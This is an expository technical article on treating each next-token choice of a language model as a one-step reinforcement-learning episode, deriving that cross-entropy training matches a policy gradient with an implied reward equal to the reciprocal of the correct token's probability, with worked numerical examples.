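# Treating the generation of one token as a complete reinforcement-learning episode

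## Language models as policies: the terms and identities needed

A language model generates text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Reinforcement learning trains a system through numerical rewards for what it does. Developers who apply it to language models usually reward whole responses. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the choice of a single token as a complete episode, meaning a full run of the task with its own reward. Under this treatment, the ordinary training loss of language models has the same gradient as a reinforcement-learning update with one particular reward. Showing this requires some vocabulary from both fields and two short pieces of calculus.

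### From a prefix to a probability

*Tokens* are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. The *prefix* is the tokens already present when the model chooses the next one. A language model is a neural network that takes a prefix as input and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, a large set of numbers, written together as $\theta$, that training adjusts.

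The network first computes a real number for each token $a$, its *logit* $u_a$. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{u_a}}{\sum_b e^{u_b}},$$

where $s$ is the prefix and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries add up to 1. Both identities below rest on these two properties.

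*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax turns them into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prefix, and runs the network again on the longer prefix. In the same illustration, after "all" is added to the prefix, "the" has a probability of .77. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Practical systems keep some randomness because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, always taking the most probable token produces generic and often repetitive text.

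### Training on given text

Most training involves no generation at all. In *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text. Let $s_t$ be the prefix at position $t$ and $x_t$ the token that actually follows it in the text. The *cross-entropy* loss at that position is

$$L_t(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t).$$

Cross-entropy compares a predicted distribution with a correct one by summing over all outcomes. Here the correct distribution puts all its weight on $x_t$, so only the term for $x_t$ is nonzero. In the four-word example, the loss is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that", the word the model gave the least probability. Training averages the loss over many positions and computes its *gradient* $\nabla_\theta$, which lists the loss's rate of change with respect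 to each parameter. It then moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues with the same loss on a smaller collection of prompts and example responses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write both objectives as sums of the log-probabilities of correct tokens. The fine-tuning objective counts only the response tokens, and every prefix includes the prompt.

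The prefixes in both stages come from the data. Even if the model puts most of its probability on a wrong word at one position, the prefix for the next position contains the correct word. This is called *teacher forcing*, and *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the model's own generation therefore never enters the loss. The method is efficient because a model must sample a response token by token, but a single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

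### The same network as a policy

Reinforcement learning describes a decision-maker that observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model fits this description without any change to the network. The state is the prefix $s_t$, the action is the token $a_t$ that the model picks, and the policy is the next-token distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The model's token $a_t$ may differ from $x_t$, the token in the data.

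The move to the next state is unusually simple here. The next prefix is the old prefix with the chosen token appended:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

In most reinforcement-learning problems the environment is partly random, as when a robot's wheel slips or an opponent makes an unexpected move. In plain text generation, as Yang and colleagues observe, all the randomness comes from the policy. Within a single response, the current state and action therefore determine the next state exactly. Because the prefix contains the whole history of the response, the next state also depends on nothing else, which is the defining property of a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeeUPO* that when a model works over several turns with tools or users, their replies also enter the prefix, so the next state is no longer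 certain.

A *trajectory* $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots)$ is the record of one run: the prompt $s_1$, the first token, the longer prefix, the second token, and so on to the last token at step $T$. Write $r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward at step $t$. The *return* of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the usual aim of training is to make the average return as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + r(s_T, a_T)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

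The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and its subscript shows what is being averaged over. Here, the average is over responses the model generates, each weighted by its probability. This average is the *whole-sequence objective*. Its prefixes come from the model, whereas cross-entropy training uses prefixes from the data.

Some versions multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate one counts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that language-model work normally sets $\gamma = 1$ because a response always ends, so discounting isn't needed to keep the sum of rewards finite. The formula for $J(\theta)$ also uses $\gamma = 1$.

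The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. The rule for appending tokens adds no factor that depends on $\theta$, so Shen and colleagues drop the environment from the gradient.

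### Two identities

Improving $J(\theta)$ requires its gradient. Changing $\theta$ changes the probability of each response, whereas in the cross-entropy loss the data are fixed and $\theta$ changes the quantity being averaged. Differentiating $J(\theta)$ directly gives a sum over every possible response of its return times the gradient of its probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly $10^{94}$ responses of twenty tokens, too many to sum term by term. The sum also can't be estimated by sampling in this form, because sampling estimates averages weighted by probabilities, and here the returns are weighted by the gradients of probabilities.

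The first identity brings them back. The derivative of $\log z$ is $1/z$, so the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) / \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Multiply both sides by the probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This is the *log-derivative identity*, and the gradient of the log-probability on its right-hand side is the *score* of the token. The division requires a probability above zero, a condition that *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes explicit in its proof and that softmax always meets. Now take any function $f(a)$ of the token, multiply the identity by it, and add up over the vocabulary:

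$$\sum_a f(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[f(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

We cannot estimate the sum on the left directly by sampling, but the right side is an average, which we can estimate by drawing tokens from the model, multiplying each token's score by $f$, and taking the mean. The same step works for whole responses, with the response's probability in place of the token's.

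For a softmax, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. The derivative with respect to any other token's logit is minus that other token's probability. In the four-word example, the score of "all" is therefore .56 for its own logit and −.33, −.15 and −.08 for the other three. According to the identity, the probability of "all" should rise at a rate of .44 × .56, or about .25, as its logit rises. Raising the logit from 1.2 to 1.3 increases the probability from .443 to .468, which matches this rate, since .025 divided by 0.1 is .25.

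For the second identity, set $f(a) = 1$ in the formula above. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1 whatever the value of $\theta$, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

*The average score under the policy is zero.* This fact is used throughout policy-gradient theory but has no standard name; OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* calls it the "expected grad-log-prob lemma". For the logit of "all" in the example, the score is .56 when the model picks "all", which has probability .44, and −.44 when it picks another word, which has probability .56. The average is therefore .44 × .56 − .56 × .44 = 0. The network's parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits,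 so the average score is zero for them too.

Multiplying the score by a number that depends on the prefix but not on the chosen token keeps its average over the model's own tokens at zero, because the number factors out of the average. The average is generally not zero when the tokens come from another source, such as a training text. Suppose token $b$ follows prefix $s$ in the text a fraction $q(b)$ of the time. The average score for the logit of $b$ over the text's tokens is then $q(b) - \pi_\theta(b \mid s)$, which is zero only where the model already matches the text. Cross-entropy training follows this average, raising the logits of tokens whose probability under the model is lower than their frequency in the text and lowering the logits of those whose probability is higher.

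### Where an episode ends

An *episode* is one run of the task, and a reward counts only within the episode in which it occurs. The way text is generated does not determine where an episode should end, and researchers end it in one of three places. For example, suppose the prompt is "So long and thanks for" and the response is "all the fish", with each word as one token and an end-of-sequence token after the response.

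The whole response can be one action. The state is then the prompt, and the episode ends when the response is complete. *CPGD* (2025) calls this the response-level formulation. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, calls it a "bandit", after problems in which an agent takes one action, receives a reward and stops. This formulation needs one score for the complete response. Wolfe considers it a natural fit for current practice, because graders mostly judge finished answers and don't show whether any particular token helped.

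The second option makes each token a step in a long episode, so the example is one episode of four steps. This is the setting of $J(\theta)$ above, and it needs a reward at every step, though most may be zero. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a learned estimate of people's preferences, often gives every step a reward. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the final token receives the score for the whole response, and every token receives a small penalty that discourages drift from a reference model.

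These two choices can express the same task. Han and Hu assign the response's entire score to the end-of-sequence token and zero to every other token, so the rewards add up to the original score and the two objectives are equal. The gradients are also equal. Treating the response as one action multiplies the grader's score by the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the sum of the gradients of the individual tokens' log-probabilities.

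Alternatively, each token can be its own episode. *One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a complete trajectory of length one, and Wu and colleagues adopt the idea from that paper. The example then becomes four episodes, each of which starts from a given prefix and ends after one token. The prefix can come directly from existing text. The reward must be available immediately and depend only on the prefix and the token. *One-Token Rollout* computes it by comparing the token with the one in the training data, which saves the computation needed to generate full responses.

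Splitting the response into four one-token episodes changes which rewards each token can receive credit for. The update for "all" then includes only the reward for "all", whereas in the long episode it also includes the rewards for "the", "fish" and the end token, because these later tokens may depend on it. The one-token version is far easier to compute, so it is important to know when it gives the same update to $\theta$ as the long one.

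## The one-token objective and its gradient

Because the model picks its token $a$ at random, training on one-token episodes aims to raise the average of the reward $r(s,a)$. For a fixed prefix $s$, that average is

$$J_t(\theta \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a).$$

This is the *one-token objective*, in the form that Wu and colleagues use. The sum has one term for each token in the vocabulary. The parameters $\theta$ affect only the probabilities, because the prefix is given and each token's reward is fixed. In the whole-sequence objective, $\theta$ also affects which prefixes the model reaches later in the response.

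### The gradient for the parameters

The derivation takes four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \\
&= \sum_a r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].
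\end{aligned}$$

The first line writes the average as a sum. The second moves the gradient inside the sum and past the reward, which does not depend on $\theta$. The third applies the log-derivative identity to each token, and the fourth rewrites the weighted sum as an average over tokens sampled from the model. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) derives the same result for a choice among actions with no prefix. The same argument works with a prefix because the prefix is fixed throughout.

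The step to the second line fails if the reward changes with $\theta$, as in methods that compute the reward from the model's own probabilities. The product rule then adds a term for the change in the reward. Training code can remove this term with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when differentiating.

### The gradient for each logit

The gradient is easiest to read at the logits. Write $\pi(a)$ for $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ and $r(a)$ for $r(s,a)$. The log-derivative identity turns the softmax scores into the rate at which each token's probability changes with the logit $u_v$ of token $v$, which *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) also gives:

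$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial u_v} = \pi(a)\big(\mathbb{1}(a = v) - \pi(v)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a=v)$ is 1 if $a$ is the token $v$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the rewards and summing over the vocabulary gives

$$\frac{\partial J_t}{\partial u_v} = \sum_a r(a)\,\pi(a)\big(\mathbb{1}(a = v) - \pi(v)\big) = \pi(v)\,r(v) - \pi(v)\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) = \pi(v)\big(r(v) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the policy, which is $J_t$ itself. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, obtain this formula from the general one for long episodes by allowing only one state and setting the discount factor to zero.

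A token's logit therefore rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if it is below, in proportion to the token's probability. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. C has probability 0.1 and earns a reward of 1, while A and B earn nothing. The average reward is then 0.1.

| Token | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.07 |
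| B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The three gradients add up to zero, as they do for any rewards. The logits of A and B go down because their reward of 0 is below the average of 0.1. A gradient step of size 1 adds the last column to the logits and changes the probabilities to about 0.681, 0.205 and 0.114. The probability of B goes up slightly even though its logit goes down, because the logit of A goes down by more.

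### Why unlikely tokens get small updates

If one token has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that token's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The gradient is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25. At $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01, which is reasonable because the expected reward is already close to its maximum. At $p = 0.001$ it is about 0.001, even though the expected reward is close to 0.

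This happens because of how a softmax turns logits into probabilities. Raising an unlikely token's logit by 0.1 multiplies its probability by roughly 1.1. This adds almost 0.01 to the average reward if the token's probability was 0.1, but only about 0.0001 if it was 0.001.

Cross-entropy training doesn't have this problem. In the example, only the term for C in the sum is nonzero, so the parameter gradient of the expected reward is $0.1 \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi(C)$, and the logit gradient is 0.1 times (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). If C were the next word in a training text, the cross-entropy update to the logits would be (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), which points in the same direction but is ten times as large.

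*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for questions with two possible answers, where several tokens can express the same answer, such as "4" and "four". Any token that expresses the correct answer earns a reward of 1. The paper compares a supervised update with a reward-based one for a simple softmax model, starting from the same parameters and prompt. Both updates separate the two answers in the same direction, but the reward-based separation step equals the supervised one multiplied by the model's total probability for the correct answer.

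The smaller update has an advantage in the setting Liang and colleagues study. By the logit formula, two tokens with equal probability and equal reward get equal updates, so the reward-based method creates no preference between "4" and "four". Supervised training raises the probability of whichever one the example contains. They show that, under certain conditions, learning such a preference is enough to cause errors on a task the model had already mastered, while the reward-based update causes none.

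When several tokens earn rewards, the factor $\pi(v)$ can also make the logit of a worse token grow faster than that of the best one for a while. Mei and colleagues consider three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and two similar starting policies. Training converges quickly from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but they call 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 a "bad" start. The reason follows from the logit formula, which gives a gradient at the bad start of about 0.009 for the best action and 0.038 for the second best, so the second best's logit initially grows more than four times as fast.

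### Summing over the vocabulary or sampling from it

If the reward of every token is available, a program can compute the gradient exactly, without sampling noise, by summing over the vocabulary. One pass through the network gives all the probabilities. If the reward is available only for tokens the model picks, for example because a slow or costly grader has to judge each one, the program must estimate the gradient from samples.

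The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to draw one token $a$ from the policy and compute $r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$. The average of this estimate is the exact gradient, but a single draw can be far from it. In the example, the model picks A or B nine times out of ten, and the estimate is then zero. When it picks C, the estimate of the gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). For the logit of C, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.27, three times the gradient of 0.09.

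Averaging over $K$ independent draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$. In the example, 256 draws reduce it to about 0.017. But if the only rewarded token is rare, with probability 0.001, there is a 77% chance that all 256 draws miss it and the update is zero.

Ming and colleagues sample 256 tokens at each position of a training text. They give a reward of 1 to the token $x_t$ that appears in the text and a lower reward $\beta$ to every other token. Sampling isn't strictly necessary, because both rewards are known in advance. The other tokens have total probability $1 - \pi(x_t)$, so the objective is $\beta + (1-\beta)\,\pi(x_t)$ and its exact gradient is $(1-\beta)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(x_t)$, which requires only the probability of $x_t$.

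Their sampled update also differs slightly from the gradient of $J_t$, because they draw from a flattened version of the policy to try more unlikely tokens and do not reweight the draws to compensate. *SWE-OPD* (2026), which trains a coding model on scores from a teacher model, includes such a correction for tokens drawn from an older version of the policy. It multiplies each draw's contribution by the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was drawn. The average over draws then equals the exact gradient over the full vocabulary, provided that the older policy could have produced every token the current one can. The proof holds the prefix fixed, so it does not account for how $\theta$ affects which prefixes the model visits.

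The exact sum is practical only because the episode ends after one token. Summing over even two-token responses would be impractical. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the top of the range in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), computing the second token's probabilities would take 128,000 passes through the network, one for each possible first token. Each of the roughly 16 billion two-token responses would also need its own reward. Whole responses are too numerous to sum over, so training on them relies on samples.

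### REINFORCE and the contextual bandit

The sampled estimate is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for neural networks with random outputs and named the family of methods REINFORCE. Each weight $w$ changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln g}{\partial w},$$

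where $g$ is the probability of the output given the input, $\alpha$ sets the step size and $b$ is an optional baseline. With $b = 0$, this is the reward times the score, as in the one-token gradient. Williams proved that when all weights share the same $\alpha$, the average change is $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward.

That theorem assumes *immediate* reinforcement, in which the reward is "determined by the most recent input-output pair only", and an environment that draws each input independently of the earlier ones. The main result of the 1992 paper is therefore about one-step episodes.

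Williams treated delayed reward separately, under the name *episodic REINFORCE*. The network runs for several steps and receives a single reward at the end, and the update multiplies that reward by the sum of the scores from all the steps. This also follows the gradient on average, but it was especially slow in simulations. Williams found this unsurprising, because the method spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. For tasks with a reward at every step, Williams suggested treating the run as several episodes that all start at the beginning and so overlap, unlike one-token episodes, but did not work out the details.

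Other researchers study the one-step problem as the *contextual bandit*. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, define it as a repeated game. In each round, the world draws a context together with a reward for every available action. The player sees the context, chooses one action and learns only that action's reward. Their motivating example is online advertising, where the context is a visit to a web page, the actions are the ads that could be shown, and the reward is the revenue from a click. The choice of ad does not determine which visit comes next. Langford and Zhang describe reinforcement learning with episodes of length one as essentially the same setting.

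In a one-token episode, the prefix is the context, the vocabulary is the set of actions, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. The chosen token must also not determine the next context. Teacher forcing meets this requirement, but generating text from the model's own outputs does not, because each chosen token becomes part of the next prefix. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) applies the same requirement to training that treats the whole response as one action, which meets it because the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

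One-token generation does not fully match the formal definition, for two reasons. First, the definition calls for independent draws, but prefixes from the same text overlap heavily. This does not affect the gradient at any one prefix, or the average of these gradients over a fixed set of prefixes. Second, a bandit player sees only one reward per round, while a reward based on the training text is available for every token at once. *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* (Chen, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *cost-sensitive classification* for one-step problems in which all the rewards are available.

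### Why expected reward is hard to optimise

Knowing all the rewards removes the sampling noise, but expected reward under a softmax is still hard to optimise. Gradient methods work most reliably on *concave* objectives, where any local maximum is also a global maximum. Mei and colleagues prove that $J_t$ is not generally concave in the logits, even with a single state.

They also prove that exact gradient steps still reach the best action if training can adjust each logit independently. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, the shortfall from the best possible reward after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best action's lowest probability during training. If all $K$ actions start equally likely, the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. With 50,000 tokens, this drops below 1, the largest possible shortfall, only after 12.5 billion steps. Training may be much faster than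 this bound, but they show that the shortfall cannot shrink at a better rate than $1/t$.

Sampling weakens the guarantee. Williams describes a simple REINFORCE method for two actions that always converges to choosing only one of them. It moves towards the better action on average, but an unlucky run of draws can make it settle on the worse one.

In a language model, all the logits depend on shared parameters, so training cannot adjust them independently. Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter using a model with five actions and one parameter $w$. The logits are $2w$, $w$, 0, $-w$ and $-2w$, and the rewards are 1, 2, −1, 2 and 1. The average reward is 1 at $w = 0$ and peaks at about 1.11 when $w \approx \pm 1.38$. Combining $n$ copies of this example gives a model with $5n$ actions, $n$ parameters and $2^n$ separate peaks. All the peaks are equally high, but Chen and colleagues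 note that a small change could make one higher than the rest. Gradient ascent could then stop at a lower one. This worst-case example does not show that real networks have so many peaks.

A more common difficulty is the *plateau*, a region where the objective is almost flat. The factor $\pi(v)$ creates one whenever the model gives nearly all its probability to a poor token. Chen and colleagues avoid it by training on a *surrogate*, a different loss that is easier to minimise and whose minimum also gives nearly the best expected reward. One version turns the rewards into a target distribution with a softmax and trains the model to match it. The update for token $v$'s logit is then the target probability minus $\pi(v)$, which stays large when a good token is unlikely. The update in cross-entropy training has the same form, with the target taken from the training text.

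They compared these objectives on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with the rewards for all ten labels available. After 250 passes through the data, the network trained on expected reward misclassified 19.9% of the test images. The error was 10.4% with log-likelihood, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, and 10.7% with matching the target distribution. Expected reward also led to the highest error on the training images, so the network was failing to fit the data rather than fitting it too closely. With much longer training, all the methods except one based on squared error reached about 6.5% on the test images. In this experiment, expected reward could produce an equally good classifier, but it took far more computation.

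The difficulty also depends on the data. Chen and colleagues ran another CIFAR-10 test using a published dataset that recorded only one chosen label and its reward for each training example. With 50,000 examples, training directly on expected reward gave an error of 8.7%, close to the 8.3% of their best surrogate, while training only to match a target distribution gave 16%.

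## Cross-entropy as a one-token policy gradient

In the example with tokens A, B and C, the cross-entropy update pointed in the same direction as the update from a reward of 1 for C, but it was ten times as large. A reward of 10 for C makes the two updates equal. That reward is 1 divided by C's probability of 0.1, and Wu and colleagues show that the same formula works for any prefix and any correct token.

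### The implied reward

Let $x$ be the token that follows prefix $s$ in the training text. Cross-entropy training raises $\log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)$. Wu and colleagues rewrite the gradient of this quantity as an average over tokens drawn from the model:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s) &= \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(x \mid s)}\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x \mid s) \\
&= \sum_a \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
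&= \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the chain rule. The second turns the single term into a sum over the vocabulary, in which the indicator removes every token except $x$. The third applies the log-derivative identity, and the fourth rewrites the weighted sum as an average. The result has the form of the one-token policy gradient, with a fraction where the reward would be. That fraction is the *implied reward* of cross-entropy:

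$$r_{\text{CE}}(s, a) = \text{sg}\left(\frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right),$$

where $\text{sg}(\cdot)$ is the stop-gradient. A token that matches the text earns the reciprocal of its probability, and any other token earns zero. In the example:

| Token | Probability | Implied reward | Reward minus average | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −1 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
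| C | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

The average reward is 0.1 × 10 = 1. It equals 1 at every prefix because the correct token, which has probability $\pi(x)$, gets a reward of $1/\pi(x)$. The logit formula $\pi(v)(r(v) - \bar r)$ then gives $1 - \pi(x)$ for the correct token and $-\pi(v)$ for every other token, which is the usual cross-entropy update.

The logits of A and B fall because their reward of zero is below the average reward of 1. A softmax policy can therefore discourage bad actions without the negative rewards that many reinforcement-learning methods use. Wu and colleagues attribute this effect to normalisation, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and any increase for C must come from the other tokens.

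This holds for the other tokens as a group but not for each one. As with the reward of 1, a gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of B, here from 0.2 to 0.22. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for a small step and notes that the change in the probabilities usually differs from the change in the logits.

### Other ways to divide the same gradient

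The gradient depends on the product of two numbers for each token, how often training draws the token and how much reward it earns when drawn, so the gradient alone does not determine the reward. Li and colleagues use this product as the general form for losses of this kind. When tokens are sampled from the model, C comes up a tenth of the time, so a reward of 10 gives a product of 1. When they come from the training text, C comes up every time, and a reward of 1 gives the same product. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes this second view and describes fine-tuning as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset, with the advantage of every correct token set to 1.

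*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also averages over the model's own outputs but splits the implied reward into two factors, a reward of 1 for an exact match and an *importance weight* of $1/\pi$. The weight corrects for sampling from the model when the aim is an average over the text.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues treat the whole response as one action in their derivation. The model receives a reward of 1 only if it reproduces the entire example response, and this reward is weighted by the reciprocal of the response's probability. For an example of twenty tokens that each have probability 0.5, the weight is about a million, whereas the one-token version gives twenty separate rewards of 2. The gradients are still equal, because in both versions dividing by the probability cancels the chance of drawing the right output and leaves the sum of the gradients of the tokens'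 log-probabilities. For their training method, they switch to single tokens because weights for whole responses can be numerically unstable.

### Does the division make training unstable?

Some researchers blame problems with fine-tuning on a weight equal to the reciprocal of the token's probability, which is large when that probability is small. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that the gradient becomes too large when the model gives the example a low probability. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, derive the same weight and warn of "gradient explosion". Li, He and colleagues disagree because the probability of drawing the token cancels the weight, so the logit gradient stays bounded.

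The algebra supports Li and colleagues. If C's probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, its implied reward would rise from 10 to 1,000, but the gradient for its logit would rise only from 0.9 to 0.999. No entry of the logit gradient can exceed 1 in magnitude. The parameter gradient may still be large, but that would be because of how the network computes its logits, not because of the reciprocal.

The warning would apply to a program that estimated the gradient by sampling single tokens from the model. If C has a probability of 0.001, the estimate for its logit would be 999 in one draw out of 1,000, on average, and zero in the rest. Cross-entropy training avoids this noise because it takes the correct token from the text and computes the average exactly.

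The division gives unlikely tokens far more weight than a fixed reward of 1 would. Li and colleagues see a benefit and a danger in this. An unlikely token in an example may teach the model something new, or it may be a mistake or an arbitrary choice of wording that overrides something the model had right. The loss does not distinguish between these cases. Several training methods change the reward for this reason, and only experiments can show whether a change helps.

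### Why the stop-gradient is essential

The implied reward depends on $\theta$, because it contains the model's own probability. Suppose a program tried to maximise the expected reward directly, without the stop-gradient. The expected reward would be

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = 1$$

for every value of $\theta$, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The model would learn nothing.

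The product rule shows how the learning signal disappears. Write $r$ for the reward without the stop-gradient. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s) = 0.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) in the example. The second is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The two terms cancel because raising C's probability makes the model pick C more often but lowers the reward for C in the same proportion. The stop-gradient removes the second term.

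The program must still recompute the reward before the next step, because no fixed reward produces the cross-entropy gradient throughout training. If C's probability has risen to 0.2, the new reward is 5, and the gradient for C's logit is 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8, which matches the cross-entropy gradient. If the reward stayed at 10, the gradient would be 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6.

The identity therefore holds between gradients, not between objectives. Li and colleagues call the reward-based loss a "gradient surrogate" and state that its gradient is not the derivative of an expected reward in which the reward itself varies with $\theta$.

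The average implied reward therefore cannot show whether training is working, since it stays at 1 throughout, but the cross-entropy loss does show progress. Theorems about maximising a fixed expected reward also do not carry over, because two functions can have the same slope at one point and different shapes elsewhere. Mei and colleagues proved that expected reward is not generally concave in the logits, whereas $\log \pi(x)$ is concave in them.

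### When a prefix has several continuations

A one-token episode needs a reward that depends only on the prefix and the token. Wu and colleagues argue that the implied reward meets this requirement because the dataset determines the correct token, which makes it a "static property" of the prefix. This is true of one position in one text, but in a large corpus the same prefix can occur many times with different continuations. For example, "The meeting starts at" may continue with "nine" in one document and "noon" in another.

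Let $p(a \mid s)$ be the fraction of occurrences of prefix $s$ in which token $a$ comes next. Token $a$ then earns $1/\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in a fraction $p(a \mid s)$ of cases and zero in the rest, so its average implied reward is

$$\bar r_{\text{CE}}(s, a) = \frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose A, B and C follow the prefix in 50%, 20% and 30% of cases, while the model still assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average rewards are about 0.71, 1 and 3. The logit gradients are $p(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, or −0.2, 0 and 0.2.

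Once the model's probabilities match these frequencies, every token has the same average reward, 1, so the gradient averaged over many occurrences of the prefix is zero. Individual updates are still nonzero. For example, if the next occurrence of the prefix continues with C, the update to the logits is (−0.5, −0.2, 0.7).

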